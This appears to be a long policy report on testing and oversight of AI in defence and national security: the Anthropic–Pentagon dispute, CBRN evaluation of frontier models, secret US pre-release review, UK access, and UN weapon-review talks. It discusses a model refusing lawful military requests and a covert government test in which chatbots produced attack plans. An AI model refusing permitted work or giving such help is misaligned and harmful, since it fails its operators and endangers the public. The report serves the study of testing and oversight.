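Anthropic says that the designation punishes it for its views on safety and that the court stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors. Seventeen former national-security officials supported its request for a new hearing. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that Hegseth announced his decision before completing the review the law requires. They also argued that companies can't keep their safety promises if the Pentagon can blacklist them for any safeguard it dislikes.

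The designation that the appeals court upheld was still in force in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings three times since 2018.

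Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much wider restriction than the two limits reported from the talks. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said not for "war activities", but US forces had used it in the Iran campaign after the talks failed.

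### What role can a vendor have in validation?

The court ruled on whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, but not on how often Claude refuses lawful requests. Testers could measure this by giving the model, in its military configuration, several thousand lawful requests from past exercises and counting the refusals. Even if the rate was below 1 in 1,000, a headquarters that sends 5,000 requests a day might still get up to five refusals a day, so staff would need a second model or a manual procedure. Competitors' models may also refuse lawful requests, and testers could run the same requests through them.

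No trial can show whether a company will withdraw its product during a dispute. The department has to deal with that risk through its contracts, by keeping a copy that the company can't switch off or by having a replacement ready. It would face a similar problem if the company went bankrupt.

Vendors still have to take part in validation because only they know what data a model was trained on, where it failed in their own tests and what changed between versions. But they shouldn't choose the independent test set or decide whether the model has passed. The department's manual already separates these roles for supervised learning, but it excludes generative AI such as Claude.

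A vendor's limits on use are harder to classify, because some are warnings about reliability and others are objections to the use itself. A limit on fully autonomous weapons may be partly a warning about reliability, and testers can investigate whether the model is reliable enough. But a company could object to domestic surveillance even if the model made no errors. The department has a good argument that elected governments should decide which lawful operations to carry out, though a company can also argue with good reason that it may decline to sell.

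The January strategy removes both kinds of limit by putting "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts. But a use can be lawful even if nobody has tested the model for it. If vendors can't restrict untested uses, the department's own testers have to identify them, and they need candid information from the vendor. A company that saw a competitor lose its contracts over restrictions might be less frank about its model's weaknesses. There is no published evidence that this has happened, but testers could reduce the temptation by stating in the contract that a warning about reliability doesn't count as a refusal to supply.

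When an agency ends a contract under NSPM-11, it can grant an exception of up to a year for "test and evaluation arrangements". A similar exception for Claude would let testers give it and its replacement the same staff problems and see whether the replacement refuses less often but makes more mistakes.

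## Who tests general-purpose models for CBRN risk, and who sees the results?

The Defense Department can require access for testers in its contracts because it is buying the product. Someone who wants to test whether a chatbot would help someone with CBRN weapons usually has no such contract, and in the United States depends mostly on the developer's consent.

No organization has everything a good test needs. The developer has the model, including versions without safeguards. Governments hold the weapons secrets, so they know which answers would help an attacker most. Outside researchers have the least stake in the result, but they usually see neither the secrets nor the unreleased model. If a model gives a detailed answer about nuclear weapons, the developer can't tell whether it is right, and a university physicist may suspect that it is but can't check. A weapons scientist can tell, but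 can't confirm it to either of them without giving away the secret.

The table compares four ways to divide the work. An accredited third party is an outside tester whose competence and independence an authority has checked.

| Who tests | Expertise | Access to the model | Conflict of interest | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model, lacks weapons secrets | Complete | Earns money from release | What the company chooses |
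| Government | Can use weapons secrets | What the developer provides | May want the model for itself, or want its country's companies to win | What officials choose |
| Accredited third party | Varies, and needs clearances for secrets | Depends on the contract or the rules | Small, if the developer can't choose or dismiss it | Whatever the accreditation rules require |
| Developer and government together, in classified facilities | Combines both | Can be complete | Both partners may prefer a quiet result | Usually very little |

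Joint classified testing is best suited to nuclear weapons risks, because the most important facts are secret. Much of the relevant biology is in published papers, so an accredited civilian laboratory could do more of the testing for biological risks.

### The Energy Department and CAISSI

The US government divides this testing partly by type of weapon. The Department of Energy leads the tests for nuclear and radiological risk through NNSA, its warhead agency, and coordinates assessments of chemical, biological and other threats across the government. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the main government contact for AI companies.

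CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed legally non-binding agreements to give it access to their models before and after release (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. The centre evaluates models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

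According to NIST, the agreements allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part. In principle, an NNSA scientist could therefore judge a model's answers without telling the company why one was dangerous. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government that gives feedback on the evaluations.

The centre is small for this role. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British counterpart has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. As of May, no law made CAISI permanent. The White House removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days in April, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor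 resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been doing both jobs since.

CAISSI also seems to have had little influence over major decisions in 2026. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, the centre was only peripherally involved, although it appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company took it offline. In their published safety reports on these models, the companies credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US centre with none. CAISSI's findings may be classified, or the companies may have agreed not to publish them, so this is weak evidence about its skill and better evidence that outsiders can't judge its work.

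### What does Executive Order 14409 require?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold.
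2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses the threshold, which would make it a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

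The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. Developers may still feel pressure to take part after the government blocked Mythos and delayed GPT-5.6.

The order is about hacking, and its text mentions neither CBRN weapons nor the Energy Department, though it allows coordination with "other agencies, as appropriate". A model that was exceptional at biology but mediocre at hacking could therefore fall below the threshold. The framework that officials wrote afterwards may be broader. According to people briefed on it, cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Biological risks could count under that definition, but *Scoop* found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art".

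The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. This is a serious gap for CBRN risk because testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. If testers find a problem after release, the developer of a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open model can't recall downloaded copies or stop users from removing safeguards. CAISI has tested open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but a voluntary arrangement with American companies doesn't give it access to DeepSeek's models before release.

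Thirty days is enough for benchmarks and some expert red-teaming, but much too short for a laboratory trial like the eight-week one in 2025. The order sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer could comply by offering three days. Testers could use a month to compare the new model with an older one that had already been through a long trial. They would have to repeat the long trial occasionally, because small differences between successive models add up. CAISI also has its own agreements with the companies, which may allow longer access.

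### The unpublished framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before officials finished it on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). White House staff went through it with companies on 4 August. The same day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

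The public and much of the industry, including smaller developers, don't know which models the framework covers, what its thresholds are or who the trusted partners are, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). A start-up with a promising biology model therefore can't tell whether the government would want to see it or which tests to prepare for.

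The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or disclose who took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to publish the framework.

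Another non-profit, Protect Democracy, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It later narrowed its request to the framework's text, the documents identifying trusted partners, the legal authority for the framework, and records on a related cybersecurity clearinghouse.

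On 30 October the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director replied that all 30 records it had found were exempt from release. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the records include a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The framework was still secret in early November, though a judge could order its release.

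The office cited three exemptions for the seven pages, covering classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged material such as internal deliberations. Classification would be easy to defend for the benchmark's questions but harder to defend for all seven pages, since the published order already describes the main steps. The exemption for deliberations also seems to fit a draft better than a finished document that officials have gone through with companies. Without the text, however, outsiders cannot tell how much of it would help an attacker.

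### The order to stop publishing

CAISI used to publish some of its assessments. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that in June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, told it to stop while they put the executive order into effect. The centre kept testing models and sharing results within the government. Hindustan Times carried the report as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

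The sources described a struggle over who controls testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more. Some other officials thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's power, while David Sacks, a White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow model releases.

The Commerce Department announced CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May and had removed the page by 11 May, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that the White House had ordered the removal. Copies of the announcement remain on other sites.

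Some Republicans also objected to the halt. In a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), Senator Ted Budd accepted that the NSA should have a role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He pointed out that its public reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. The Associated Press reported that members of Congress began asking about the halt in August and that the centre had not resumed publication by 8 November.

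The White House has moved closer to running the centre. In October it planned to bring in three of CAISSI's senior officials, who would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might now alter or tone down findings to please the industry, while others thought the centre could gain influence and money. Both could happen, though the report describes no case of an altered finding. If CAISSI publishes nothing, outsiders would have little chance of noticing one.

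The arrangement may change again. In November the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

### Britain loses access and regains it

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has tested many American models before release under voluntary agreements. In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access. Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

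A senior US official told Politico that these were American companies and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This is a reasonable argument for models that are good at hacking, since a government can fix its software before others get the model. It is much weaker for biological risk, because 30 days would do little to prepare a country's hospitals.

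Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations. The company was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's report. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, and that his institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The British government responded to the reports by saying that the risks "do not stop at national borders", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

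Access returned within weeks. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that he did not list them all and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* called the restored access a reversal by Washington. Narayan was confident about the latest generation but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

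A second government's test is valuable because different testers miss different things. If each had a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous capability, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it only 9 per cent of the time. But UK AISI's test can prevent harm only if it happens before release. If US officials used their full 30 days and the company released the model the next day, UK AISI would be testing a model the public already had.

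### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer and see its models before release. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month six technology companies signed a voluntary pact with President Trump that includes an outside auditor. An auditor typically checks whether a company followed its own procedures, while an evaluator tests the model. A company could therefore pass an audit with a poor CBRN test, as long as it ran the test as planned.

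The Associated Press reported that by 8 November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies kept the pact. Companies can also limit what outside evaluators see, or stop using them. Some outside review does take place, and outsiders can sometimes read the criticism. For example, they could read that reviewers of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 criticized the company for relying on so few experts.

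A company that can drop evaluators can obtain a misleading clean report even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model is dangerous and each of five firms has an independent 20 per cent chance of missing the danger. The chance that at least one firm misses it is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67), and a company that hired all five could publish only the clean reports. Companies could remove the suspicion of selective reporting by announcing every evaluation before it starts and publishing all the verdicts. Evaluators embedded in a company may also grow reluctant to fail its model, like testers who join a weapons programme early.

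The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the executive order the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no outsider would catch a mistake. It proposes something closer to an accredited third party. The Defense Department would designate federally funded research centres to assess models, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

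These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. But their main customer is the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. One of the proposed assessors, the Institute for Defense Analyses, also manages test data for the Pentagon's operational test office. A centre might hesitate to tell the department that the benchmark was badly designed. The proposal is still an improvement, because a second group of experts would at least see the evidence. It concerns the cyber benchmark, but NNSA's nuclear tests could use the same structure.

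Testers can also work without the developer's consent. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that GAO covertly tested four chatbots in spring 2026 for help with conventional attacks, and later published its conclusions but not its prompts or which model gave which answers. Such a test can reveal that safeguards failed, but testers with ordinary accounts see only the released version, so the result comes too late to influence the release.

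### How much should testers publish?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the content of a test. A list of questions about nuclear weapons, chosen by people who know the answers, would show an attacker which problems matter. Secrecy also keeps the questions out of models' training data. Even a score can help an attacker. Novices often struggle to tell good answers from bad ones, so if officials announced that a model had answered nine of ten questions on a narrow topic correctly, a novice would know to trust it on that topic.

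Officials may also worry that companies, which cooperate voluntarily, will share less if the results become public. There is some evidence against this. OpenAI defended CAISI after the centre had published assessments, and by then all the leading US developers had signed agreements with it.

The case for publication is strongest for the test method. The 2025 laboratory trial found that models made no significant difference to how many novices finished, but it was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Readers could discover this only because the researchers published their numbers, and the finding alone would have reassured them. A secret government test could be just as weak, and the officials relying on it might not realize.

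Testers can publish a good deal without revealing anything dangerous. One way to divide the information would be:

| Information | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test design, number of participants and margin of error | Everyone | Outsiders can judge the test, and an attacker learns little |
| Who tested which version, and for how long | Everyone | Readers can spot a three-day test or an outdated model |
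| Whether the model crossed a threshold | Everyone, once the developer has fixed the safeguards | Naming a model earlier could tell an attacker which one to use |
| Scores on narrow topics | Cleared reviewers | An attacker could learn which answers to trust |
| Questions, answers and weapons facts | Cleared reviewers who need them | The content itself could help |

Scale AI already does part of this with its chemistry benchmark by publishing the scores and keeping the questions private. The approach in the third row works well for closed models, but not for an open model already in circulation, because no fix can reach every copy. Officials would then have to decide whether to warn the public about the model, which would also alert attackers to it.

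Reviewers with security clearances are useful only if they don't answer to the officials whose work they check. Congress could assign these reviews to its own auditors and require them to report publicly whether they had seen all the evidence and whether they agreed with the officials' conclusions.

Testers could also prove that they hadn't changed a secret threshold after seeing the result. Before the test, they would write the threshold in a document, add a long random number and publish a hash, which is a short code calculated from the whole document. Finding a different document with the same hash is practically impossible, and the random number stops outsiders from working out the threshold by trying every likely value. After the test, reviewers could open the document, recalculate the hash and confirm that the threshold hadn't changed, though they would still have to judge whether it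 was sensible.

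## What do international law and other governments require?

Reviewers with clearances can check a government's secret tests only if that government gives them access, and states rarely give each other access. International law obliges most states to check a new weapon before they use it, but each state does its own checking and can keep the result secret.

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States and Türkiye have not, though the United States reviews its weapons under its own rules.

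### How does a weapon review work?

Armies organize reviews differently, but their lawyers usually have to do five things:

1. Decide whether the item is a weapon, or a means or method of warfare, at all.
2. Establish how the army expects to use it, where and against what targets.
3. Check whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon outright, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers.
4. Check the general rules. A weapon is unlawful if its nature is to cause unnecessary suffering, or if nobody can direct it at a military target or limit its effects as the law requires.
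5. Approve it, reject it, or approve it with conditions, such as a ban on using it near towns.

A buyer has to do this even if the seller already has, because the two may have joined different treaties or plan to use the weapon in different places.

AI can make it hard to decide what a legal review of a weapon should cover. In September 2026 a UN expert group described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and "technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a networked force, the sensor that finds a target and the program that confirms it may change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the description could require review of any sensor that could feed data to an autonomous weapon. Reviewing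 every sensor separately would be unmanageable. Lawyers could instead approve a list of permitted connections and treat any addition as a change to the weapon.

The general rules are also harder to apply to AI. A lawyer reviewing a rifle asks whether a soldier can aim it accurately, and leaves the choice of target to the soldier. An autonomous weapon partly automates that choice, so the lawyer has to judge in advance whether a commander could use it and still distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions.

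The lawyer needs test results for each setting to do this. Suppose a weapon chooses its targets with the vehicle tool, which recognizes 90 per cent of tanks and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. On a desert front with 50 tanks and 50 civilian trucks, it would pick out 45 tanks and 1 truck. On the edge of a town with 5 tanks and 995 civilian vehicles, it would pick out 4 or 5 tanks and about 20 civilian vehicles. A lawyer might approve the weapon for the desert and forbid it near the town, but couldn't do so from a single accuracy score. The law sets no acceptable error rate, so the lawyer would still have to use judgement.

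The file would also need to show how the weapon behaves when it loses its data link, how long it can keep attacking after someone activates it, and how many errors its operators catch. Mexico's delegate made a similar point during the UN drafting, saying that legal reviews were necessary to identify in advance the conditions that would make a system's use lawful, according to an automatic UN transcript.

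### When does an update need a new review?

Article 36 doesn't mention software updates. The December 2025 draft *Rolling text* from the UN Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems says states should review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. It also says states should ensure that a system can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use.

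Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, wanted the word "significant" removed because it could allow states to skip too many reviews. The worry is reasonable, but without the word, states could have to do a legal review almost every time they retrain a model, and lawyers might start approving updates without reading the results.

A state could define "significant" with a number. For example, it could require a new review whenever the share of civilian vehicles mistaken for tanks rises by more than one percentage point on a fixed, secret test set. It would have to compare each update with the last version that lawyers reviewed. If it compared each update only with the one before, ten updates that each added 0.4 points would raise the rate from 2 to 6 per cent without triggering a review. A new environment or type of target should also trigger one, even if the software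 hasn't changed.

### Why are the results seldom public?

Researchers have usually found only about two dozen states that conduct reviews systematically. The true number may be higher because states don't have to announce their reviews. Some states that buy simple weapons from abroad may have no review procedure.

Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish its findings, and states have good reasons not to. A useful review, like a completed safety case, lists a weapon's weaknesses. It may also contain a manufacturer's trade secrets, and the doubts of a government's own lawyers could be quoted against it in court after a strike.

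States could still publish their review procedures, as several have. They could say who conducts reviews, whether the lawyers can reject a weapon, whether the lawyers receive results from independent testers, and how many systems were sent back last year. These facts would help outsiders distinguish a serious review from a formality, while revealing very little to an enemy.

### What did the UN talks agree on testing?

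The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 member states make decisions by consensus. Its task was to draft elements of a possible "instrument" without deciding whether that would be a treaty, and it held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. On the evening of 4 September, during the last session, the chair proposed that delegates "stop the clock". The session ended in the early hours of 5 September, but the report's official adoption date is 4 September.

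The December draft said states should make sure they understand the capabilities and limitations of systems by "conducting testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". It also called for training and for measures against automation bias and bias in data sets.

The draft covered the right subjects but required little. A state could comply by running a single simulation and skipping live trials. Stop Killer Robots rightly cautioned about testing based on "realistic simulations". The draft also didn't specify who should do the testing or how much would be enough.

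The December draft said that states "should" conduct legal reviews. By the last evening the paragraph apparently said "must", judging by Türkiye's statement in an automatic UN transcript. But Türkiye said for the record that "must" only restated obligations each state already had, and that it would conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

The final report also dropped some terms that testers would have found useful. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, or design and development. Human Rights Watch blamed states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. The chair said when presenting the report at a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that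 its measures still rested on a requirement that people can understand a system's use and expected effects.

A conscientious tester would have to measure reliability to meet that requirement, even if the text doesn't mention it. Losing an explicit reliability requirement matters more when a state wants to do less. If the report had said that a weapon must be reliable, other states could have asked for the weapon's failure rate. Now they have to argue that understanding a weapon's effects requires knowing how often it fails.

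### The review conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty hoped that the CCW's review conference would start formal negotiations. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour in September, 70 of them members of the CCW. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the proposal.

The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Instead, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument by consensus and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed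 a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee in October that called for negotiating an instrument.

Reports differ on who was responsible for the failure of UN talks to produce a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, says that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's reporting, puts most of the blame on Russia. In that account, diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and said the Americans had looked for a compromise. It also says that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye were among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. Persuading Russia alone might therefore not have produced a treaty.

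States that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere, as they did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. Their treaty could set much stricter testing rules because the most reluctant states would be absent. But it would not bind those states, some of which are building the weapons.

### What did the military AI summit agree?

Governments have also held summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 and produced a declaration of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, risk assessment, robust testing and training for operators. The declaration also encourages states to share information about their oversight where national security allows.

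Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit endorsed its document. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine did, while the United States and China declined. The United States had endorsed the documents from both earlier summits, and China had endorsed the first.

The declaration isn't binding, so even a signatory can decide for itself what "robust" means. An earlier US-led political declaration, from 2023, also isn't binding, but it is a little more specific. It calls for rigorous testing within well-defined uses and throughout a system's life. Such texts can still be useful inside a government. A test officer who wants six more weeks of testing can point to the country's public promise, although a minister can ignore the officer.

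### National and allied rules

Whether a rule is binding depends partly on who would enforce it. The table compares the main documents outside the United States.

| Document | Who must follow it | What it requires on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | States that have joined Protocol I | A legal decision on each new weapon, with no set test method |
| The UN expert group's 2026 elements | Nobody yet | Understanding of a system's use and effects |
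| REAIM declaration, 2026 | Nobody, though signatories have made a political promise | Robust testing, without a standard |
| Britain's JSP 936, Part 1 | Defence Ministry staff, and suppliers through their contracts | Verification and validation throughout a system's life |
| NATO's principles for responsible use | Nobody by law, though allies have agreed to them | Reliability that allies can test within stated uses |
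| EU AI Act | Companies and public bodies, outside purely military uses | Evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models, among other duties |
| China's 2022 paper on autonomous weapons | Nobody, since it states a diplomatic position | No test method |

JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), is the nearest British equivalent to the Pentagon's manual and guidebooks. Its first part is a directive that defence staff must follow, and it covers AI generally, an advantage over the narrower US manual. But it is an internal rule, so a minister can change it without a vote in Parliament, and a civilian harmed by a badly tested system couldn't normally sue over a breach of it.

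NATO's members agreed in 2021 that their AI should be lawful, accountable, traceable, reliable and governable, and that they should reduce bias. In 2023 a NATO board started work on a certification standard to turn these principles into checks that developers could follow. NATO's revised 2024 strategy called for testing arrangements across the alliance. NATO doesn't appear to have published a certificate that would oblige one ally to accept another's test results.

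Common certification would be useful because allies increasingly share software. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. If staff in one country discover that the software doesn't flag outdated records, staff in the other countries need to know. But a certificate for the software couldn't cover everything, because each country supplies its own data and trains its own analysts. It would have to list the data and type of unit in the original trial, so that an ally could tell which tests to repeat.

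The EU AI Act is binding law, but it does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Those systems don't have to meet its requirements on data quality and human oversight. For example, the act doesn't cover a drone's targeting model, even if a private company builds it. If the company sells the same model to a city for counting traffic, the act can apply to that use. The exclusion leaves defence to national governments, which are responsible for national security under the EU's treaties.

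The act matters more for CBRN risk. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply lists CBRN weapons among these risks. A company that sells such a model in Europe must therefore test it by law, while in the United States such testing rests mostly on voluntary agreements. The company still does most of the testing itself, so European regulators need enough specialists to recognize weak tests from written accounts of them.

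China's 2022 paper to the UN group proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features: they are lethal, act without human intervention throughout a mission, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, a state could avoid the ban by adding a way to stop the weapon. Chinese diplomats welcomed the 2026 report, and Antena 3 lists China among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol. China's military doesn't appear to have published anything about how it tests AI that is as detailed as the US manual.

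Russia told the same preparatory meeting that human control is important but that each state should choose the forms and methods it uses. Under that approach, no state could object that another state's method doesn't work.

### Can anyone check the nuclear pledges?

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia doesn't appear to have made an equally explicit pledge.

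The 2022 promise is worded more broadly than the 2024 statement, so it also covers mistakes that a false alarm could cause. Suppose an AI system analyses satellite data and reports an attack, and a president who has seen nothing else orders a launch. This fits the 2024 statement because a human made the decision, but it would probably break the 2022 promise because no human took part in producing the information behind that decision.

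Outsiders currently cannot check either pledge. To allow a check, a state would have to open its command system to a rival, which might then learn how to disrupt it. Even a visit to a launch centre would prove little, because visitors could watch officers turn keys without learning how much of the warning on the officers' screens came from software.

The pledges still have some value. When a government has promised human control, its own officials can cite the promise to object to a proposed system, and its legislature can turn the promise into law and have cleared staff check compliance. This makes domestic verification more realistic than international verification for now, although it does little to reassure a rival that distrusts the whole government.

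### Could states verify one another's testing?

Arms control precedents show that rivals can share some test results if both expect to benefit. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could inspect each other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year and agreed to exchange flight data from up to five missile tests a year.

Missiles are much easier to inspect than software because they are large and take years to build. Two drones can look identical even if only one needs a human's approval to fire, and a technician can remove that requirement by loading a file.

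Random checks would help a little. Suppose a state has secretly loaded 20 of its 200 drones with software that doesn't ask for approval. Inspectors who choose 10 drones at random, and can read the software reliably, have about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20. But the state could remove the software before the visit and reload it afterwards. Inspectors would need continuous monitoring to rule this out, and hardly any army would accept a rival's monitor inside its weapons.

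A state could publish a hash of the software its lawyers reviewed. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and publishing it would commit the state to that version of the software without revealing it. After a disputed strike, investigators could calculate the hash of the software in the weapon and compare the two. If they differed, that would show that someone had changed the software after the review. The comparison wouldn't show whether the review was any good, and investigators would need to obtain the real software, which the state might refuse to hand over.

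States are likely to refuse to share detailed failure results. Türkiye asked the UN group to record that nothing in its report requires states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology, and a state would be at least as reluctant to share failure results. The December draft encouraged only voluntary exchanges of practice on legal reviews, subject to security and commercial limits.

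Sharing methods is easier. The United States already publishes its manual, and another army can use the rule about withholding test clips from developers without learning how any American weapon performed. States could also share scenarios. During the expert group's final session, the UN's disarmament research institute ran four workshops on realistic cases of armies using autonomous weapons, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The participants discussed legal questions, but engineers could turn such cases into test scenes that each state runs privately. If states reported only whether they had run the tests, they would reveal no weaknesses, but nobody could verify their reports.

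Allies could go further by watching one another's trials. Two armies that plan to fight side by side each have a strong interest in knowing whether the other's drones recognize their tanks. Each could send vehicles and observers to the other's range to see the result. Governments can share tests of commercial models more easily than tests of weapons, as the UK AI Security Institute's work on American models shows. The institute's access to those models, however, depends on the companies and the US government.

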